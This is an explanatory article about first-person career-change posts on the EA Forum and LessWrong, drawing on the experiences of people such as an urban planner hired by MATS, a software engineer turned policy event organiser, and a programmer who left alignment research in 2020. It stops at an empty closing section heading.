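# Career-change stories as informal advice on entering AI safety

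## What are these posts, and who writes them?

A career-change story is a first-person post about an attempt, successful or not, to move into AI safety. AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research, AI governance (work on laws, policies, standards and institutions) and the jobs that support them. Most stories appear on two public discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. LessWrong serves the rationalist community, whose members write about clear reasoning and the risks of AI. The writers have left data science, finance, aviation, urban planning, web design and other work, often after ten or twenty years. For several, the story was their first post on the site.

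Newcomers read these posts as advice because AI safety has no standard qualification or agreed ladder of jobs, and offers little other guidance of this kind. "There is no laid out career path here," says Nathan, who went from managing investment funds to running finance at the AI startup Goodfire, in 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety*. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article based on 25 interviews, describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience who called moving into AI safety the most complicated career transition they had made. Nine of the candidates interviewed did not know which signals employers were looking for.

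Many jobs also go to people with personal connections. gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, guessed that organisations fill as many as 30 to 50% of paid roles in the movement without an open hiring round, instead using referrals or turning volunteers and short-term contractors into staff. Conor Barnes of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied that the share depends heavily on seniority, and put it above 80% for senior hires and around 20% for junior ones. These figures are impressions, not counts, but if they are roughly right, a person who reads only job advertisements misses a good part of the market, so a stranger's account of who introduced whom becomes useful.

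A few institutions recur in the stories:

- **80,000 Hours** gives one-to-one careers advice and runs a job board, which listed more than 300 AI safety roles when Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, described it.
- **BlueDot Impact** runs courses on AI safety, which people usually take with a group of other newcomers.
- **Successif** advises mid-career and senior professionals; Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* draws on more than 400 sessions with over 200 of them.
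- **High Impact Professionals** runs a six-week programme for experienced people changing career, which 359 had completed according to Friedrich and Wasteson Wallén (2026), in *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals*.
- **EA Global** is the main conference series of effective altruism. By gergo's estimate about half of the people and sessions at these events and their smaller EAGx counterparts are concerned with AI safety.
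- **MATS** is a research training programme that places scholars with mentors and also employs operations and management staff. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* puts the admission rate close to Harvard's.

### When people write

The writer's stage in the career change matters more than their old profession, because it limits what they can know. Someone one month into the attempt can describe a plan, while someone who has found a job can identify the step that led to it. People in between can report what they have tried and how employers have responded so far, but they cannot yet tell which of their efforts will lead to a job.

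Luis Montoya wrote at the very start of a career change. Montoya, a physicist by training, was a data scientist at Mercado Libre, the Latin American e-commerce company, working on models that detect credit fraud. A video by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience, led Montoya to 80,000 Hours and then to effective altruism. *My Journey Towards AI Safety Research* (Montoya, 2025), posted on a personal website on 29 June 2025, announced the career change and the goal of becoming a researcher at a leading AI lab or a safety startup in around two years. Montoya planned to work on interpretability (finding out how a model does what it does) and alignment (making models act in line with human values).

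Three weeks later Montoya published *An Outsider’s Roadmap into AI Safety Research (2025)* on LessWrong. Montoya opens by saying that the decision to switch came one month earlier, then sets out a full course of preparation. Phase 1 covers programming, mathematics and deep learning, Phase 2 covers AI safety itself, and Phase 3 covers research and a public portfolio. Each phase ends with questions readers can use to test themselves, such as whether they could reproduce a simple machine-learning paper from scratch. Montoya estimates that the mathematics would take a couple of weeks to refresh for someone with a scientific background, and six months or more for someone without one.

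Montoya was open about being only somewhere between Phase 1 and Phase 2. The guide combines published advice, mainly from 80,000 Hours and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, with Montoya's own perspective. Its advice on Phase 3 is therefore based on what Montoya had read rather than experience.

Moneer, a consultant with more than 14 years' experience in leadership and project work, wrote *To the bat mobile* a few months further into a career change, while on a self-declared career sabbatical. About 40% of Moneer's time went on job applications and work tests (sample tasks that employers set during hiring). Networking, unpaid consulting and upskilling (study or practice to qualify for the new field) took about 20% each. Moneer had held more than 100 one-to-one conversations and had two courses on AI alignment still to finish. The post describes Moneer's method before anyone could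 tell whether it would work.

Posts written in the middle of a job search have a different tone. *Not knowing how this ends* is by a woman who left a 20-year career in aviation in September 2025 with no other job arranged. She tells her story as a template with blanks because she doesn't know the ending. She was exploring several fields, including AI safety and governance, animal welfare and global health. Her applications had brought occasional encouragement and steady rejections with little explanation, so she lists the possible reasons as unticked boxes: perhaps she lacks expertise, networks badly, or faces very strong competition. She notes that many of the transition stories she has read come from people for whom something has already worked out.

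*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) also describes a transition still under way, after about six months of effort. Marais is a freelance web designer and developer, and so a "generalist" in the field's sense of someone who specialises in neither research nor policy. By June 2026, Marais had some promising leads but no contracted work.

People also write these posts at different stages of a career change. Jim Chapman, an urban planning consultant, first published *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) while still looking for a job, and added an update above the original text after MATS hired him. Lucie Philippon wrote *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations* only after the job it describes had ended. A former software developer in Canada wrote *An AI safety career switch postmortem* after giving up on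 the switch, using the format that software teams use to review a system failure.

### Profiles by another hand

Some career-change stories on the EA Forum are profiles written by an interviewer. Much of the text is in the person's own words, and newcomers use these profiles the same way they use first-person posts. Cameron Holmes, who went from finance software to MATS, is a good example because there is more than one account of the move.

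Holmes studied aerospace engineering and then spent ten years in London as a product manager, building data and analytics tools for the finance industry. Holmes's interest in AI safety grew slowly, from online videos in about 2017 or 2018 to serious reading during the pandemic. In the summer of 2023 Holmes decided to pursue it fully, then had a careers call with 80,000 Hours that August and took a BlueDot course in technical alignment in early 2024. The course project was unexpectedly useful because it showed Holmes to be "technically very rusty", and Holmes began to apply for roles outside research. Holmes had a second daughter at around this time, would not leave London and wanted a stable, permanent post, which ruled out grants and fellowships (fixed-term training or research placements). In January 2025 Holmes started at MATS as a research manager, helping scholars to plan projects, prepare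 for meetings with their mentors and apply for jobs. Holmes later moved to the UK AI Security Institute.

Frances Lorenz profiled Holmes for *Mid-career transitions in Effective Altruism*, a series written for a themed week on the EA Forum in July 2025. Toby Tremlett had announced the week in *Career Conversations Week* (2025), and Lorenz gave three reasons for the series in a comment there: AI had come to feel scarier, funding for global health had worsened, and Lorenz had long wanted more community-building for mid- and late-career people. Four such people agreed to talk. Lorenz writes on the series page that drastic career changes take courage, especially when they bring a pay cut and uncertainty, and hopes the profiles will help others considering one.

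In each profile, Lorenz narrates the career in the third person, quotes the subject on the hard parts and closes with the subject's advice. Holmes tells other parents to be deliberate, find a community and write down their motivations. Kathleen Perell, the subject of *Corporate law to CEA operations*, recommends organisations with rigorous thinking and trustworthy people, and warns against waiting for perfect timing. Perell works at the Centre for Effective Altruism rather than in AI safety, since the series covers the wider movement. Her profile also describes how a career story helped her change jobs. While looking for a way out of law, she found an article on operations work by Amy Labenz, another lawyer who had made the change. Perell wrote to Labenz and the two had a call. Months later Labenz contacted her about a legal role, and Perell took it.

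Holmes has since told the story again in *About my Job*, a first-person account of research management that was meant to appear alongside Lorenz's profile but came out only as Holmes was leaving MATS. The 80,000 Hours interview is a third version, and the details differ slightly. In the profile, Holmes recalls applying to ten things without getting an interview. In the 80,000 Hours version, the total is perhaps 20 applications, a few of which led to work tests.

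Other organisations collect such stories. 80,000 Hours presents its interviews as a substitute for speaking to people who have made the move, and ends by inviting readers to apply for a call with one of its advisers. BlueDot (2025) began a podcast, *BlueDot Stories*, about the backgrounds of people working on AI; one early guest had received 700 job rejections before joining Google DeepMind. An older collection, *How to become an AI safety researcher*, describes the paths of eleven researchers and the patterns its author noticed across them.

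### Why people write

Most writers say they want to help whoever comes next. Chapman calls the post "one way of giving back", and Montoya hoped that a public record would move other people to look for work they care about. Moneer gives four aims in a section headed "Why Write?". Two are to encourage others on a similar journey and to make it easier for friends and colleagues to consider AI safety. The other two, to reflect more deeply and to consolidate the lessons from the search so far, benefit the writer even if nobody reads the post.

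Writers also want something back from their readers. The postmortem's writer published it to invite comment on what had gone wrong and how to do better. Marais asked for people with complementary skills who might help start a project, such as a service that connects freelancers with AI safety organisations. The aviation writer made no specific request, but one reader replied at length, suspecting that she was competent but had trouble showing that she belonged. The reader suggested sending fewer, better applications, volunteering where people in the movement could see her work, and staying at the EA Hotel, a residence in Blackpool with a wide network of former guests.

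Some people write these posts because others encourage them to. Philippon thanks Linda Linsefors for encouraging the post, and the themed week of 2025 encouraged many people at once. Tremlett argued in *Career Conversations Week* that "we hold collective knowledge about careers that we haven't shared", and asked for descriptions of jobs, accounts of looking for work after university "(successfully or not)" and stories from people with decades-long careers. Tremlett's retrospective, *Career Conversations*, lists the total as 37 posts. Annika Burman, who had contributed a post about an internship abroad, commented on the retrospective that she would probably never have posted on the Forum without the event, because her piece felt more personal than what she usually saw there.

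Writers also have a professional motive, because a career-change story that helps strangers can also serve as part of a job application. Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people who run organisations working on AI safety, and the respondents strongly advised job seekers to be public about their work and their "personal journey". Employers need evidence that a candidate can do the work and is energetic and reasonable, and public writing provides some of it. Montoya's *Roadmap* makes the same point: "Your learning journey becomes your credential."

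Marais had heard this advice repeatedly and doubted that it suits everyone. Marais argued that writing in public makes sense for someone who wants to work in communications, but less obviously for an operations specialist. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed in the comments. He thought candidates should show that they have succeeded at the thing they want to be hired for, which usually involves no writing. He made an exception for recruiters, who have few better ways than writing to demonstrate their skill.

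## How did the writers who found a place get in?

Chapman had been running organisations for decades, but he still searched for about a year and a half before MATS hired him to run its operations. At first he spent most of his time getting to know AI safety and the people in it. Lucie Philippon found AI policy work about three months after leaving a software job, but the introduction came through a community where Philippon had already spent two years.

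### Jim Chapman, from urban planning to MATS

In 2023 Chapman was 57, the managing principal of an urban planning consultancy, and could retire in a year. He had last applied for a job in 1994. His son had told him about effective altruism and the risks of AI on bike rides and over table tennis, and Chapman grew tired of worrying without doing anything. He could search for a long time because his workload at the firm had fallen, his family encouraged him, and he had money for courses and travel.

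Between late 2023 and December 2024 Chapman spent about 740 hours on the career change. The hours in the last column are calculated from the shares he published and rounded to the nearest five.

| Activity | Number | Share of time | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses | 3 | 16% | 120 |
| Career coaching programmes | 5 | 11% | 80 |
| Conferences | 4 | 9% | 65 |
| One-to-one talks | 136 | 9% | 65 |
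| Podcasts | 100 | 17% | 125 |
| Papers and video lectures | 27 | 6% | 45 |
| Job applications | 21 | 11% | 80 |
| Trying to start an organisation | 1 | 10% | 75 |
| Contract work | 3 | 11% | 80 |

The 136 talks took about half an hour each, and together they took less time than the applications. Chapman concluded that study was essential but would not by itself lead to a job offer or a recommendation. He decided to look for "quick, cheap tests that connect me with people".

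He also assumed until about April 2024 that little of his experience would count in such a different field, which "certainly seems silly" to him in hindsight. He then began applying for senior operations posts, which made up 19 of his 21 applications. One employer had 372 applicants for an operations manager. Another had 170 for an operations lead, and Chapman was among the 20 or so who reached the work test. By January 2025 all 21 applications had failed.

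In the first four months of 2025, Chapman looked at 73 openings and applied for 27. He did seven work tests, which took 27 hours and paid $1,510, and had eight interviews with five organisations. MATS made him Operations Director on 3 June 2025, after about 50 rejections. He reported 21 applications for 2024 in his original post and 24 in the later update. The higher figure fits the number of rejections better, since it brings the total to 51 applications, one of which succeeded.

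Chapman's route to MATS began when an adviser at Successif persuaded him to attend EA Global in London in 2024. There he went to a dinner given by Catalyze Impact, which runs an incubator for new AI safety organisations. He wanted to find a job, not create one, and hesitated to apply. By November he was more open to the idea, and he was among the roughly 10% of some 250 applicants who got a place. In the incubator he met researchers from Cadenza Labs, which works on detecting dishonesty in language models, including a former MATS scholar. He worked unpaid for six months as their part-time chief operating officer. When the group met at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2025, they stayed for another week to work together in the two buildings that MATS uses.

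A failed application also helped Chapman. He had applied to be head of operations at the Centre for Effective Altruism and had met its chief executive. The Centre gave the job to someone else, but months later it hired him as a contractor to draw up its first operations budget. Of the four references he gave MATS, one came from that work, two from the incubator and only one from his career in planning. Before his MATS interviews he asked nine of his new contacts for advice, and through them he met three people with links to MATS, including another candidate for the same post.

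Chapman thinks he already had the skills he offered MATS before he began his search, and that he had not improved them much since. He had gained the field's vocabulary and history, a sense of which organisations did what, and people who could vouch for him. He doubts that this particular combination of activities was essential.

Interviews with employers suggest why the new contacts might have mattered so much. Three organisations told the interviewers for *New talent is coming to AI safety* that they struggled to assess credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions that test familiarity with the community, such as events attended and terms known, more than professional competence. MATS's directors knew, or knew of, every organisation from the search that Chapman listed on his CV. They could probably judge a reference from one of them more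 easily than 20 years at a planning firm.

One reader of Chapman's original post thought the plan was a mistake. The reader argued that a 57-year-old with decades of industry knowledge was an ideal candidate for "earning to give", which means keeping a well-paid job and donating much of the income. The reader thought donations would do more good than years of job-hunting, with the odds worsening as he aged. Another commenter pointed out that Chapman had been ready to retire from the old job. Chapman conceded that donating might well have more impact, and sooner, but said he was not ready to be so rational or selfless. He was somewhat burnt out, and he wanted to work on the problem himself. The objection concerned his odds at the outset, which were poor, so the job at MATS does not refute it. Chapman later gave $1,000 to each of eight organisations, most of which had helped him.

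### Lucie Philippon, from software to policy events

In the summer of 2023, Philippon was finishing a software engineering degree that had required keeping a job, and so was free to leave that job. Philippon thought every job in AI safety was extremely competitive and expected to need a few years to build skills and connections, but the search took about three months. Philippon concludes in *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations* that getting into AI policy without experience is "somewhat easy" for people who take the initiative and accept some tradeoffs.

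Philippon also had connections to AI safety before leaving the software job. Philippon lived in a group house with effective altruists, two of whom worked on AI safety, and had already attended several conferences and volunteered at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. After leaving, Philippon applied for any training programme, fellowship or entry-level post that seemed reachable and went back to volunteering at CeSIA, where the work was running events, proofreading, facilitating meetings and writing strategy proposals. Philippon looked especially for tasks that everyone else was neglecting.

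In December 2023 Nicolas Miailhe, an AI policy expert, asked CeSIA's executive director for someone to run an event. Philippon had already seen the role advertised on the organisation's Slack but ignored it, because it was an internship for a student with event-planning experience, and Philippon was not a student and had no such experience. The director knew that Philippon was available and had seen Philippon's volunteer work, and got in touch personally. Miailhe later said that the director's recommendation was the main reason for accepting Philippon's application.

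Philippon ranks the causes of the hire in this order:

1. the referral, and the volunteering that led to it;
2. two years of involvement in the French effective altruism and AI safety communities;
3. a close match to the job, since Miailhe urgently needed a French speaker who knew about AI safety;
4. money and flexibility.

Money comes last on the list, but Philippon might have had to refuse the offer without it. The salary was low, and savings and unemployment benefits let Philippon accept before knowing whether a grant would come through, which it eventually did. Earlier freelance work also made it easy for Miailhe to hire Philippon as a contractor.

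From January 2024 to February 2025, Philippon organised a seminar on AI risk for policymakers from around the Pacific, then AI Safety Connect, a side event at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The work was mostly ordinary event production, with invitations, venues, suppliers, schedules and checklists to manage. Knowledge of AI safety helped mainly at the start, in planning the programme and choosing whom to invite. Both events took place, but Philippon found it the hardest job of a short career and regrets not making a fixed amount of weekly mentoring a condition of accepting it. After it ended, Philippon took a break and went to the Bay Area to look for another project.

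Chapman and Philippon had both done unpaid work where someone with connections could see it. That route is not open to everyone. One senior professional interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* offered to volunteer and still faced high barriers.

### What other professions bring, and what they lose

Moneer, who was on a career sabbatical when writing *To the bat mobile*, also got in through a referral. Moneer had been principal of a school in Abu Dhabi for ten years, then an evaluation specialist and freelance consultant in London. In September 2024 Moneer co-hosted a session on difficult conversations at a conference in Berlin. Another co-host later became Moneer's adviser at Successif and recommended Moneer for a job there. Moneer has been an adviser on AI law and policy at Successif since July 2025.

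Much of what Moneer had learned in schools proved useful. Experience managing staff led to weekly mentoring sessions with the director of an AI safety organisation, and then to a seat on its advisory board. Experience inspecting teaching led to a review of how BlueDot monitors the people who run its course discussions. Moneer logged more than 170 such actions, only a few of which led anywhere.

Lawyers face a different difficulty, because "AI governance" already has another meaning in their profession. Katalina Hernandez, a data protection lawyer, was once responsible for AI policy across eight jurisdictions at a multinational. In *Musings from a lawyer turned AI safety researcher shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2025, Hernandez describes conferences where safety researchers talk about dangers that existing law does not address, while privacy professionals talk about classifying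 each use of AI correctly under the law. Inside companies, assessing AI risk is largely the job of the privacy professionals.

Hernandez now does independent legal research, reading technical safety papers, reproducing their main claims and matching them to duties under laws such as the EU AI Act. The lawyer's habit of defining terms has been useful in this work. Hernandez objects that most proposals to ban artificial general intelligence define it by its result, as AI that could cause human extinction, and so leave loopholes. Nuclear agreements instead rely on quantities that inspectors can measure, such as 8 kg of plutonium. Hernandez does not claim to know the equivalent for AI, and finding one would take technical knowledge that few lawyers have. In October 2025 Hernandez helped organize a "Law-a-thon" that paired each lawyer with a technical researcher.

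Hernandez also argues in *AI safety policy needs to train legal practitioners* that people who apply the law every day know things that policy writers miss. A commenter agreed that such experience is valuable, but warned that newcomers with long careers often want to apply their old methods directly. The commenter said the field needs people with "Beginners Mind", who will rethink from the ground up how they use their skills.

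In *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, Radzaj (2026), a barrister with over a decade in litigation and human rights, makes a broader case for the profession. Radzaj points out that lawyers have access to legislators, judges and the media, and suggests that cross-examination might improve the testing of AI models. These are still hopes about what will carry over from law, since Radzaj is at an early stage, struggling with the volume of information and asking readers for guidance.

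Other people's assumptions can also be an obstacle. A public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, wrote in a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety* that several people had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. The specialist replied that public health staff constantly make decisions under great uncertainty.

For doctors, the main losses are security and seniority. An Italian medical student in the fourth year of the course, with no advanced mathematics or programming, asked on the EA Forum whether a move into interpretability was realistic. Ryan Carey, who had left medicine for AI, thought it was, and listed four options in decreasing order of urgency:

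1. leave as soon as a full-time computer science degree, or a job in AI or effective altruism, becomes available;
2. first reach a point that one can return to, such as the end of the degree or internship, and then leave;
3. finish medicine, take a PhD in something as technical as possible, and then move into research;
4. stay in medicine.

Carey saw problems with the cautious options. Returning to medicine is possible in theory, but Carey knew of nobody who had done so after working in AI safety, and the extra years might be wasted. A PhD in a strong computer science department is hard for a doctor to get, and in a neuroscience PhD with laboratory work the student would spend three to six years moving only slowly towards interpretability. Carey suggested studying the interpretability of AI systems that make medical decisions, which is close to both fields. The student should also expect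 to lose a couple of years of seniority, have less secure jobs and perhaps move abroad. Carey also said that ability in coding and problem-solving matters far more in an AI career than in a medical one, and that a doctor might well end up managing research or advising on policy.

Physicists can sometimes reuse more of their old work. Mike Winer was a theoretical physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and now works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). One of Winer's guests at ARC wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that it has a reputation for unusually abstract work. ARC looks for mathematical explanations of why a neural network performs well, so that people can check whether it does so for the right reasons. In *AI chased me from academia*, Winer reports using tensor networks and the replica trick, both familiar tools in theoretical physics.

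Leaving physics meant a loss of identity for Winer, who compares it to breaking up with a girlfriend after sixteen years. Winer even asked ARC for a contract stating that he or she was joining as a physicist. The post is openly a recruitment pitch for ARC, which may bias its account of how much physics people still do there.

Yao, another physicist, moved into AI research rather than AI safety, joining Anthropic in 2024 and Google DeepMind a year later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), Yao compares the work to the seventeenth-century study of heat, when Boyle found a law relating pressure to volume before anyone knew what heat was. For Yao, then, the part of physics that carries over is systematic experiment, which theoretical physics had been short of for years.

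### Moving early, moving late and changing direction

Carey advised the medical student that moving earlier would probably go better. Winer took more than two years to get in. In 2023 a friend at ARC gave Winer a long reading list, and Winer visited for a week but could not explain how the assigned problem related to AI safety. In Winer's view, only ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, really understood the plan at that time.

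Winer then took the job in Princeton and spent much of 2024 on the theory of machine learning, trying to do something like alignment research in a form that academics would accept. The resulting papers did not impress academics and were of no use for alignment, though Winer learned methods that ARC lacked. During a ten-week stay in the summer of 2025, Winer guessed the probability of each step in ARC's plan, multiplied them and got 8.5%, which at first seemed a good reason to give up. Colleagues had similar estimates but thought that such a chance of preventing disaster was well worth pursuing. By the end of the summer several people could explain the plan, and ARC offered Winer a job. Winer tried to combine it with physics for a semester, found that working in two cities served neither employer, and chose ARC in December. Joining two years earlier would have saved time, but Winer did not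 yet understand ARC's plan then.

Jay, a software engineer with three or four years' experience, moved faster but changed course at a bad time. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes how Jay got a place at MATS, then called SERI MATS, and could choose between two mentors. One of them, Beth Barnes, worked on evaluations, which test whether AI models can do dangerous things. Jay doubted that governments or AI companies would act on the results, chose the other mentor, and then decided to move into interpretability. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4, and interest in evaluations grew quickly. Barnes's team had been testing GPT-4 before its release, and Jay thinks that by talking to her, Jay might have learned how seriously at least one company took such tests.

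Jay tried interpretability but could not keep up with a teammate in a two-week trial project, gave up, and realised that the work was a poor fit. By then Jay had already accepted six months' funding for it. Dividing the work with a collaborator, Joseph Bloom, rescued the project. Jay supposed that Bloom could do five times as much research as Jay in the same time, but only twice as much engineering. If one unit is the research Jay could do in a day, the project would lose five units for each day Bloom spent on engineering. Jay would need two days to do the same engineering, but the project would lose only two units. It would therefore gain three units by having Jay do the engineering, even though Bloom was better at both.

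Jay came to see upskilling differently for the same reason. Jay spent a lot of time on mathematics at MATS and now thinks it would have been better to strengthen existing engineering skills. A later linear algebra course helped with interpretability but was more rigorous than the work required. Jay also regrets treating admission to MATS as the goal, without a clear idea of what to do there.

By the end of 2023 AI companies had promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, and the British government had committed £100 million to an AI safety task force. The original objection to evaluations no longer held, so Jay applied for jobs in the area and the task force made an offer. Jay had also decided in advance to stop trying if the job search failed and funding was refused twice.

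## Why did others stop, or remain without paid work?

Jay got an offer and never had to apply that rule. A programmer who posts as rmoehn had no such rule, but he gave up in March 2020 after two funds had refused him. He had spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher.

### Four years from Kagoshima

Rmoehn's account, *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), became his most popular article on LessWrong. He had no complaints about how people had treated him, and he urged readers to stay in the field.

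He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, and had a bachelor's degree in computer science. In 2016 he became a research student at the local university, where he experimented with interrupting AI systems that learn by trial and error. He spent much of that year trying to get a job or internship in alignment. From 2017 he supported himself with part-time work and wrote software that he hoped would get him hired. Ought, a research organisation, turned him down, and he improved one of its programs anyway.

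Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, funded Rmoehn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Rmoehn settled on $5,000 a month, which he thought would sound like a lot to a student and not much to a software developer. This had to cover social insurance, time spent on accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without income. When the money ended, he applied to the EA Foundation Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and both rejected him.

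By his account, he needed funding in order to get more funding. Funding gave him time for research and for the study he needed because he knew less about mathematics and machine learning than most young alignment researchers. To get more, he needed results good enough to persuade Christiano, and relationships with people who could persuade the fund managers of his potential. But he rarely met such people in Kagoshima, for family reasons did not want to move, and felt he lacked the time and money to travel. AI Safety Camp, a research programme, accepted him for its 2020 session in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to support himself from March to May.

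Rmoehn also blamed his own habits. He had wasted time, noticed this only at the end of 2019, and had it under control just as the money ran out.

His view of what went wrong kept changing after he published the post. Two weeks later he added that his biggest strategic mistake had been to aim for results and a job from the start. He thought he would have produced results faster in 2019 if he had spent 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning. By December 2020 he thought that starting with projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area and built on each other. He had tried neither approach. He also wondered whether he should have chosen programming language theory, which already interested him, over machine learning, which had seemed more relevant. In May 2021 he added that he would also have kept building relationships with researchers in that one area.

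A commenter on LessWrong agreed that aiming for immediate results was a mistake, but saw little harm in looking for a job early and thought the real limitation was applying only to alignment organisations. The commenter suspected that most people could work as a machine learning engineer elsewhere for a year or two, then move to a safety team, and do about as much good as if they had joined the team straight from university. Rmoehn agreed and could not remember why he had dismissed the idea. After leaving alignment he had considered the same plan, "only four years late", but he took a software job as soon as possible because of the pandemic and his dislike of financial risk.

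### What has changed since 2020

Someone in rmoehn's position would now find more training and more sources of money. Few others made grants in AI safety when the Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, published when the fund closed in August 2026. Several funders now run large programmes, some of which offer career transition grants to support people while they study or look for work. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* says that the successor fund accepts applications from individuals and supports training, with grants typically between $10,000 and $150,000.

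Courses and fellowships can also provide the company that rmoehn lacked. In *deco's quick takes*, deco describes studying in Oxford with 19 other people as inspiring, because working on the material alone could feel overwhelming. Applying can also be a test of fit. McKenna wrote essays about research papers for several fellowships, including MARS, LASR, ERA and Astra, and enjoyed only one of them. McKenna thought the tests were probably worthwhile for that reason. It took rmoehn four years to suspect that reading papers and working on theory did not suit him.

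Competition for these places is severe. The Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 policy fellowship, according to its announcement, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of fellowships, courses and upskilling grants, but too few organisations that can hire the people who complete them.

### A master's degree and no interviews

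The developer in Canada who wrote the postmortem had money for training but could not find an employer. They had a first-class degree in philosophy from Oxford and had worked in software for about five years. By early 2023 they found coding exhausting, and feeling helpless about AI was worse. Machine learning researchers and policymakers seemed to be talking past each other, so the developer decided to help them communicate.

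The developer saw on LinkedIn that many people doing interesting policy work in Canada had taken a master's degree at NPSIA, a school of international affairs. The developer enrolled, won scholarships partly through a research proposal on AI, and did well, and the school asked for the developer's help teaching statistics. Nobody on the faculty knew enough about AI to assess the developer's thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, so the supervisor insisted on finding an outside expert. A senior official in the federal industry department was looking for safety research, and the developer emailed the official summaries of it every couple of weeks. The developer then got a summer internship in government.

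After graduating in October 2025, the developer applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, including jobs advertised only internally. The developer also looked up every company affiliated with the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI risks, and applied to those that were hiring. None of these applications led to an interview. SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, suggested that the developer apply for a related position, but that application failed too.

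The postmortem offers three explanations:

- **There were few jobs.** The developer saw a clear need and assumed that someone would be paying people to meet it, if not in government then in think tanks. Public spending cuts were also predictable.
- **The developer had never worked in AI governance.** SaferAI's application form asked for the most impactful area of AI governance the applicant had worked on, and the developer had no good answer.
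- **The plan began at the interview.** The developer had prepared examples from government reports and hearings to show that researchers and policymakers misunderstood each other. But employers had to believe this before they would want to interview someone who could fix it.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy: looking abroad, taking any government job first, or finding someone to make an introduction. Getting no interviews is consistent with all three explanations, so the developer could not tell which remedy to try.

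The developer was also puzzled that people who ought to know, from a doctoral student to a government official, had said things like "wow, you sound super-qualified". One likely reason for the praise is that these people had met the developer and were not choosing between applicants. An employer reading the application would have seen one internship and no job in the field. Philippon's volunteering led to work because the director who saw it knew of someone with an urgent vacancy. The official who received the developer's summaries was influential, but the postmortem mentions no vacancy.

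The developer still thinks the need is real and proposes that researchers who meet officials bring a colleague who knows policy, hiring one if necessary. This may be a good idea, but employers would have to create a job, which is harder than filling an existing one.

### Marais's first paid offer

Two careers advice services, and later people at EA Global in London, told Marais that the field needed a web designer's skills, although Marais seldom saw those skills listed on job boards. For about six months Marais treated paid work "like a side project" and volunteered for two organisations. Marais interviewed users and redesigned the events page for AISafety.com, and for IAIGA.org rebranded and rebuilt the whole site and set up a database for managing signatures.

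*Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers* (Marais, 2026), published nine days after the post about this search, reports a first offer of paid work. Marais found the offer in their inbox immediately after publishing the earlier post, so that post is very unlikely to have caused it. Marais's later comments on the Forum don't mention how the work went or whether more followed.

Marais doubts that someone looking for a full-time job would have had an offer by then. A couple of days of freelance work costs an organisation little, even if it turns out badly, and several conversations in London had ended with a proposal to try a small project together. The freelancer service that Marais is considering has a precedent in Freelancing For Good, which already offers a directory, a job board and a Slack community of more than 400 members to the wider effective altruism movement.

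Web design may be unusually well suited to freelancing. Josh Davidoff, an experienced grantmaker, commented that freelance work needs a clear end point and an agreed standard of quality. Much operations work has neither, because it involves noticing problems nobody has written down and fixing them over months. Preparing a task for a freelancer also takes staff time, which a short-staffed organisation may not have. Cathy Bogaart, a communications consultant in Canada, already freelances and finds suitable projects "few and far between". She said clients sometimes fail to pay.

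### Unpaid work and public writing

Marais's redesigned web pages are the kind of evidence that Ben West preferred to public writing, but Marais was not paid for them. West's advice is fairer to people who do not write, but it can still be expensive to follow, because people who cannot yet get paid work in the field may have to produce their evidence unpaid.

Marais had heard rumours of exploitation and thought that three conditions together left people open to it: they are worried about AI and want to help, they need to work for free before anyone will pay them, and others expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. Marais did not object to any of these conditions separately.

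Karen Maria Alston, another generalist, asked whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of her career mentors was leaving because of family obligations and the need to earn. Marais agreed that this happens, but wondered whether some of it was appropriate in a field that depends on a small pool of donors. Volunteering also has advantages. Mark Aiken, who had been taking courses in the field, thought it was probably the fastest way to learn once someone knew the basics, and Marais recommended it to a reader who was getting almost no replies to cold emails.

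A commenter who works in public affairs argued that if organisations were really desperate for generalists, they would not need to ask for months of unpaid work. The commenter compared AI safety to publishing, where many people also compete for few jobs, and suggested describing the shortage as one of *highly skilled* generalists.

West then asked how to advertise for such people. He thought "senior" suggested age as much as ability. Inviting anyone who *can* do a task tests the applicant's confidence, while asking for people who *have* done it excludes many who could learn. Referrals from people he trusts work better, but he admitted they keep him from hiring outside his circle. Aiken replied that if everyone recruited this way, the same people would just swap jobs.

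*Your goal isn't really to get a job* makes a stronger case for working in public than the one Marais criticised. According to a summary posted beneath it, it recommends producing things other people can see and criticise, including software projects and events as well as writing. West could accept most of that. However, one commenter on Marais's post pointed out that a hiring process that rewards skilful self-presentation will favour communications specialists and screen out good engineers and project managers. Even in communications, working in public may not be enough. Bogaart, who had more than 20 years' experience, considered public signals of expertise necessary but had still not found the demand for her skills that people kept describing.

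### Rejection, money and when to stop

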